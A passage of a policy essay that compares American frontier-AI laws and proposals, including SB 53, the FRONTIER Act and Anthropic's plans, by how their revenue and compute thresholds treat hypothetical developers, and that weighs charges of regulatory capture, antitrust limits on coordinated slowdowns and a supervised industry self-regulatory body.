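A and D meet every test, but only D has the heavier duties under the American laws. C meets only the Forum's test, which creates no legal duties, although C's model may be nearly as dangerous as the one it copied. B falls outside both American laws because it has never started a training run above 10^26. Its current model may not need much oversight, but it could afford many such runs, which is a reason to look at spending as well as models.

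### The new laboratory

The tests give very different results for A. The spending trigger covers it in full, as it covers D. Under SB 53, A doesn't have to publish a safety framework and faces no civil penalty. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would meet the spending condition within six months, but without revenue it would stay in the lowest tier and need no yearly audit.

A's remaining duties depend partly on whether it releases a model, because both laws require a developer to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. A laboratory with no revenue may have no public product, so it could use a leading model internally for years without publishing a report. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but not the risks of its own internal use. The federal government could still order A to stop using a dangerous model, and violating the order could cost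 up to $10 million a day, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. But officials might know too little about A to realise that they should issue an order.

A could easily leave the lowest federal tier. It would need just over $50 million in revenue over 36 months, so one large contract would be enough. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives doesn't define "gross revenues", so even interest on investors' money might count, and a billion dollars in the bank at 4% earns $40 million a year. California's threshold is much harder to reach, at $500 million in a single year.

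Anthropic's own proposal of June 2026 would cover A, B and D, but not C. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the proposal applies to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Because a developer has to meet only one of the two financial thresholds, A would be covered even with no sales.

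### Real companies near the edges

No company is publicly known to match A exactly. Safe Superintelligence resembles it in having no published product plan, but it hasn't disclosed how much compute its models use. Most other newcomers are probably too small. The 40 or so that Radical Ventures counted had raised about $40 billion in total, an average of roughly $1 billion each, enough to fund A for about six months.

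Anthropic was probably close to A's position in 2025. Dubach writes in *Two Anthropics* that its revenue grew about tenfold a year for three years, to an annual rate of roughly $10 billion. If the rate rose smoothly from $100 million at the end of 2023 to $1 billion at the end of 2024, sales during 2024 came to about $390 million. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so if it had applied in 2025, Anthropic would have been a smaller frontier developer for the whole year. That year it raised $3.5 billion in one round and released Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI tentatively placed above 10^26 FLOP. Amazon's and Google's revenue wouldn't have counted, because they held only minority stakes.

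The exemption would have ended the following January. By August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). That is more than three times the size of D. California's revenue threshold may therefore delay the heavier duties by only a year or so for a successful company that sells its models. A company that chooses not to sell could keep the exemption indefinitely.

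xAI shows how ownership can matter more than sales. It trained Grok-3 above 10^26 FLOP less than two years after its founding. Even if it had earned nothing, California's law would probably have treated it as a large developer in January 2026, because Elon Musk also controlled SpaceX, which earned billions from rockets and satellites. A rival with identical models and a less wealthy founder would have had lighter duties.

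DeepSeek was a real example of C when it released R1 in January 2025. It reported that the underlying V3 model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, yet R1 was only about four months behind the leaders. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models, but the low compute figure is the same whether or not it did.

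Meta resembled B in 2024, except that its model, Llama 3.1 405B, was nearly up to date. Although Meta was one of the richest companies in the world, it could release this strong open-weight model without coming near the American threshold.

### The case for a revenue line, and its costs

Compliance has fixed costs, because a company of any size needs lawyers, security staff and model testers. If small companies had to meet the same requirements as large ones, some might never try to train a frontier model. Representative Scott Franklin, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, argued that limiting it to heavy spenders would let smaller companies build new technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape", according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

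Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what complying with SB 53 costs. The best available figure is for an agreement outside the law. Anthropic agreed to pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative that opposes Amodei's proposals. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate. The same amount would be 40% of revenue for a company just over California's threshold, and 10% of A's budget.

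That comparison probably exaggerates the burden on smaller companies. The biggest laboratory chose to pay this sum, for far more scrutiny than SB 53 requires, and a small one has fewer models and employees to examine. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests that the going rate for a strong AI engineer is about $1 million a year. Ten such engineers would cost $10 million a year, or 0.5% of A's budget. Thomas thinks the costs of taking part in regulation are small compared with those of frontier-scale computing. The fixed-cost argument is therefore much stronger for firms that could never afford a 10^26 training run, and the compute threshold already exempts most of them.

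*More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay written before the law passed, accepts that the revenue exemption may stop the law from protecting incumbents, but objects that a model isn't safer just because a small company trained it. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

The essay also objects that the threshold counts revenue from every line of business. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. If a hospital system trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, it would immediately be a large frontier developer, whereas A might never be one. In practice hospitals will license other companies' models, as the essay notes, so the rule should affect them little. Anthropic's June proposal avoids the problem by counting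 only revenue from AI.

It is also unclear whether the definitions cover a company that adapts someone else's model. According to the essay, SB 53 does not cover such companies. A reader replied that the law's compute total includes "the original training run" as well as later changes. If that reader is right, a small firm that slightly adjusts an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP becomes a frontier developer, even though it did almost none of the computing. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same wording. Adding a sentence that states whose computing counts would resolve the question.

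Revenue thresholds can also change how companies behave. Many French labour rules start at 50 employees, and economists have found unusually many firms just below that size. A large company might similarly pay a small independent laboratory to train a model, so that neither counted as a large frontier developer.

There is no documented case of an AI developer holding down its revenue to avoid a frontier law, and a company growing as fast as Anthropic would have little reason to. Staying below the compute threshold would be easier, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models did use less than 10^26 FLOP. Better algorithms are a simpler explanation for this than avoidance. Anthropic has also asked for a lower threshold, which a company trying to avoid the existing one would be unlikely to do.

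Congress has already moved partly away from relying on revenue. The June draft of the federal bill defined a large frontier developer as one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, ArcaMax reported. The July version lowered the revenue condition and added a spending condition. It would probably have put Anthropic in the large tier in 2025. It kept the loophole for A because developers had to meet both conditions, and requiring only one of them would close it.

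### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often using them to keep competitors out. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion column in Townhall, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a new major carrier. Some fear that frontier rules could similarly keep out new AI developers.

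In October 2025, soon after California passed SB 53, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for harming startups. Anthropic was the only major AI company that had publicly supported the bill, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it". Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied to Sacks that the company would have preferred a federal standard and that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry.

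Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on X in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. For example, it wants stricter tests for frontier models than for models behind the frontier. He thought that AI tends to concentrate power anyway, because it needs so much computing, and that good institutions could limit the power of companies like his.

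Amodei was wrong in one of his examples when he wrote that SB 53 "completely" exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. As the results for A show, such a company still has to publish reports and disclose incidents if it has trained a large enough model. Its exemption from the heavier duties is still a considerable advantage over Anthropic. Lawfare notes that startups have disputed the idea that such rules spare them.

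The dispute intensified on 30 November 2026, when Amodei (2026) outlined possible federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the proposals. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block training or release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The proposals would also require a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successor, and limit how quickly capabilities advance across the industry.

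Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, again called this regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, as quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He added that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

The part about custom models is wrong about who would have to comply under the thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal. An ordinary business with a custom model would have no duties, because it neither earns $500 million from AI nor spends $1 billion on AI research. Townhall makes a similar mistake when it warns that Anthropic would clear a threshold based on model size while startups would not, since only companies above the threshold would take on duties.

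The point about fixed costs applies more strongly to a developer like A, which would have to pay for assessments, evaluators and delays before it had any customers. A company with $2 billion a year can bear these costs, but its investors may prefer to spend the money on computing. Kahn grants that large companies comply more easily, as restaurant chains do with food-safety rules, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. His analogy is only moderately reassuring, because a city can support far more restaurants than the world can support frontier laboratories.

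### Rules that are too weak

Other critics think Amodei's plan would restrain the industry too little. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he notes that Amodei's company is winning that competition and questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

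An industry can also capture its regulator by obtaining rules so mild that compliance costs little. Sacks fears that frontier rules will be too expensive for newcomers, while Karpf fears that they will require too little of the leaders. SB 53 seems closer to Karpf's worry, because large developers already did much of what it requires. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy. A law that companies can satisfy with an extra document is unlikely to keep out many competitors, but it also may not change what the leaders do.

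The choice of evaluators is also disputed. Amodei named METR as the kind of organisation that should have evaluators inside the laboratories. Sacks replied that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative writes that it gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of that foundation, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

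These connections are a good reason to let somebody other than the developer choose the evaluator, though they don't show that METR has softened any finding. The FRONTIER Act would bar a large developer from hiring an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other, but that wouldn't necessarily rule out an evaluator that shared a donor with the developer. The licensed organisations that assess very large developers would also have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry, but each developer would still choose its own.

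### May competitors agree to slow down?

Amodei first proposed in September 2026 that the leading laboratories slow down together. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces Sacks's response, in which he told them to go ahead. Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were a "duopoly" that set the frontier, so they could slow it without anyone's permission. He wrote that they should stop pretending the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

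In regulatory capture, established companies use the government to keep newcomers out, whereas members of a cartel agree to compete less with each other. A speed limit that bound only the leading developers would help newcomers catch up, but it could also save the leaders billions of dollars on training. It might therefore benefit both groups at the public's expense if the danger turned out to be small.

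Sacks was wrong that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow the frontier by themselves. Less than seven weeks after his post, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. If the two companies had stopped, Google would have reached the top sooner. A company doesn't need an exemption to slow down by itself, but Sacks also suggested that the companies "agree" not to build superintelligence, and an agreement could get them into legal trouble.

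In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If developers agreed to hold back better models, courts could see it as an agreement to limit output, which they treat severely. Safety concerns may not be an adequate defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court replied that the Act doesn't allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Amodei wrote that it would help, "for antitrust reasons", if the government mediated or enabled the discussions.

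Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues that an agreement between companies to slow down could breach Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, especially if it restricted innovation or disadvantaged new competitors. He treats cooperation on safety differently, and thinks carefully structured talks about common standards may be lawful if they don't stop other companies from entering the market or expanding.

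Under this distinction, some kinds of coordination would be easier to allow than others. The Forum's members warn one another about weaknesses and attacks, which needn't affect what any of them sells. A shared safety test is also fairly easy to defend if A can take it on the same terms as D. Agreeing on release dates is riskier, and agreeing on a capability ceiling is riskier still. A ceiling would let A catch up with D but never overtake it, so D could keep its advantage in customers and reputation.

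### An industry body with government supervision

One way to permit coordination is to put it under a public authority. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. Brokers must join, the industry pays for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Thomas proposed a similar self-regulatory organisation for AI in April 2026. Google adopted the idea in June, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed with an essay in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version that would report to the SEC.

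Thomas would, for now, require any organisation with a model trained on at least 10^26 FLOP to join. A and D would therefore be voting members, while B and C would be outside. Thomas wants the definition to include startups that develop new models, so that they have a say in the rules. Foreign developers such as Moonshot would have to follow the rules without a vote, and companies that run open-weight models would answer directly to the government supervisor.

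The membership threshold determines who pays to comply and who votes, so Thomas expects established companies to try to set it to their own advantage. He would let the supervisor control it and give most board seats to people with no material business ties to the industry. For comparison, FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Under Thomas's proposal, the industry's board members would be elected, so that no company had a permanent seat once the body had grown. Cloud providers would pay a charge based on computing, which would make the body less dependent on any one laboratory.

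These safeguards matter because the idea is so popular with the companies it would regulate. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, list Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who praised it. Amodei also supports it. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new expert agency with powers over competition and data as well as safety. Thomas anticipates this alternative and argues that Congress rarely lets an agency pay engineers $1 million a year or move as fast as an industry body can.

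ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that developers should contribute their expertise but the government must have the final say, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each weakened or worked around their own safety commitments over the past two years. Thomas's plan partly meets this demand, since no rule would take effect without the supervisor's approval, and the supervisor could write its own rules if the body did nothing.

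The three companies' own planned body would have no government oversight. Without legislation, it would also lack the antitrust exception that Thomas thinks a statute should create. He suggests that the president could meanwhile use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability. A private body without such protection could safely publish tests, but it would face more antitrust risk if its members agreed to delay their models or used its standards to shut out A.

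### Capture or sincere concern?

A company can sincerely fear its own technology and still support a rule that happens to hurt its competitors. Legislators can judge a rule by its effects without knowing why anyone supports it. But motives matter when officials decide how far to trust a company's advice.

One test of whether a company supports regulation to protect its lead is whether it held the same views when it was small. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US Senate for compulsory testing and auditing in 2023. The growth rate that Dubach describes implies that Anthropic's sales that year were only tens of millions of dollars, so it was proposing rules that bigger companies could have met more easily. This counts against the idea that it invented its concerns to protect a lead, although an ambitious startup might also support rules that it expects to meet easily once it has grown.

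Another test of capture is whether the company asks for rules that burden it more than its rivals. Anthropic expects a compute threshold of 10^25 to affect it more than most competitors. In September, Townhall treated Amodei's silence about product liability as evidence of capture. It argued that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits, but that liability rises with what a product does and would cost Anthropic money. In November, Amodei wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. A company seeking comfortable federal rules would probably want the opposite on both points.

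Anthropic has also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The delay is more persuasive than an essay, because a leader that waits gives its competitors time to catch up. But outsiders can't easily tell how far the delay set Anthropic back, or whether some of it would have happened anyway. Anthropic also voluntarily waits 14 days before letting a new model help with research on its successors, while Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days for legislation.

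Some of the best evidence is not yet available. If Anthropic fell well behind and still supported the same rules, it would be harder to argue that it wanted them to protect its position. Researchers could also compare new laboratories just above and just below a threshold to see whether those above it raised less money or trained fewer models. Funding for newcomers continued to boom after SB 53 took effect, but the law requires so little of most of them that this is almost no evidence of what stricter rules would do.

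The amendments that companies request in private would be especially revealing. Amodei says Anthropic objected to SB 1047's threshold because it was too low and would have covered smaller companies. His defence would be much less believable if Anthropic's correspondence with legislators showed that it had asked them to cover startups more broadly or Anthropic more narrowly.
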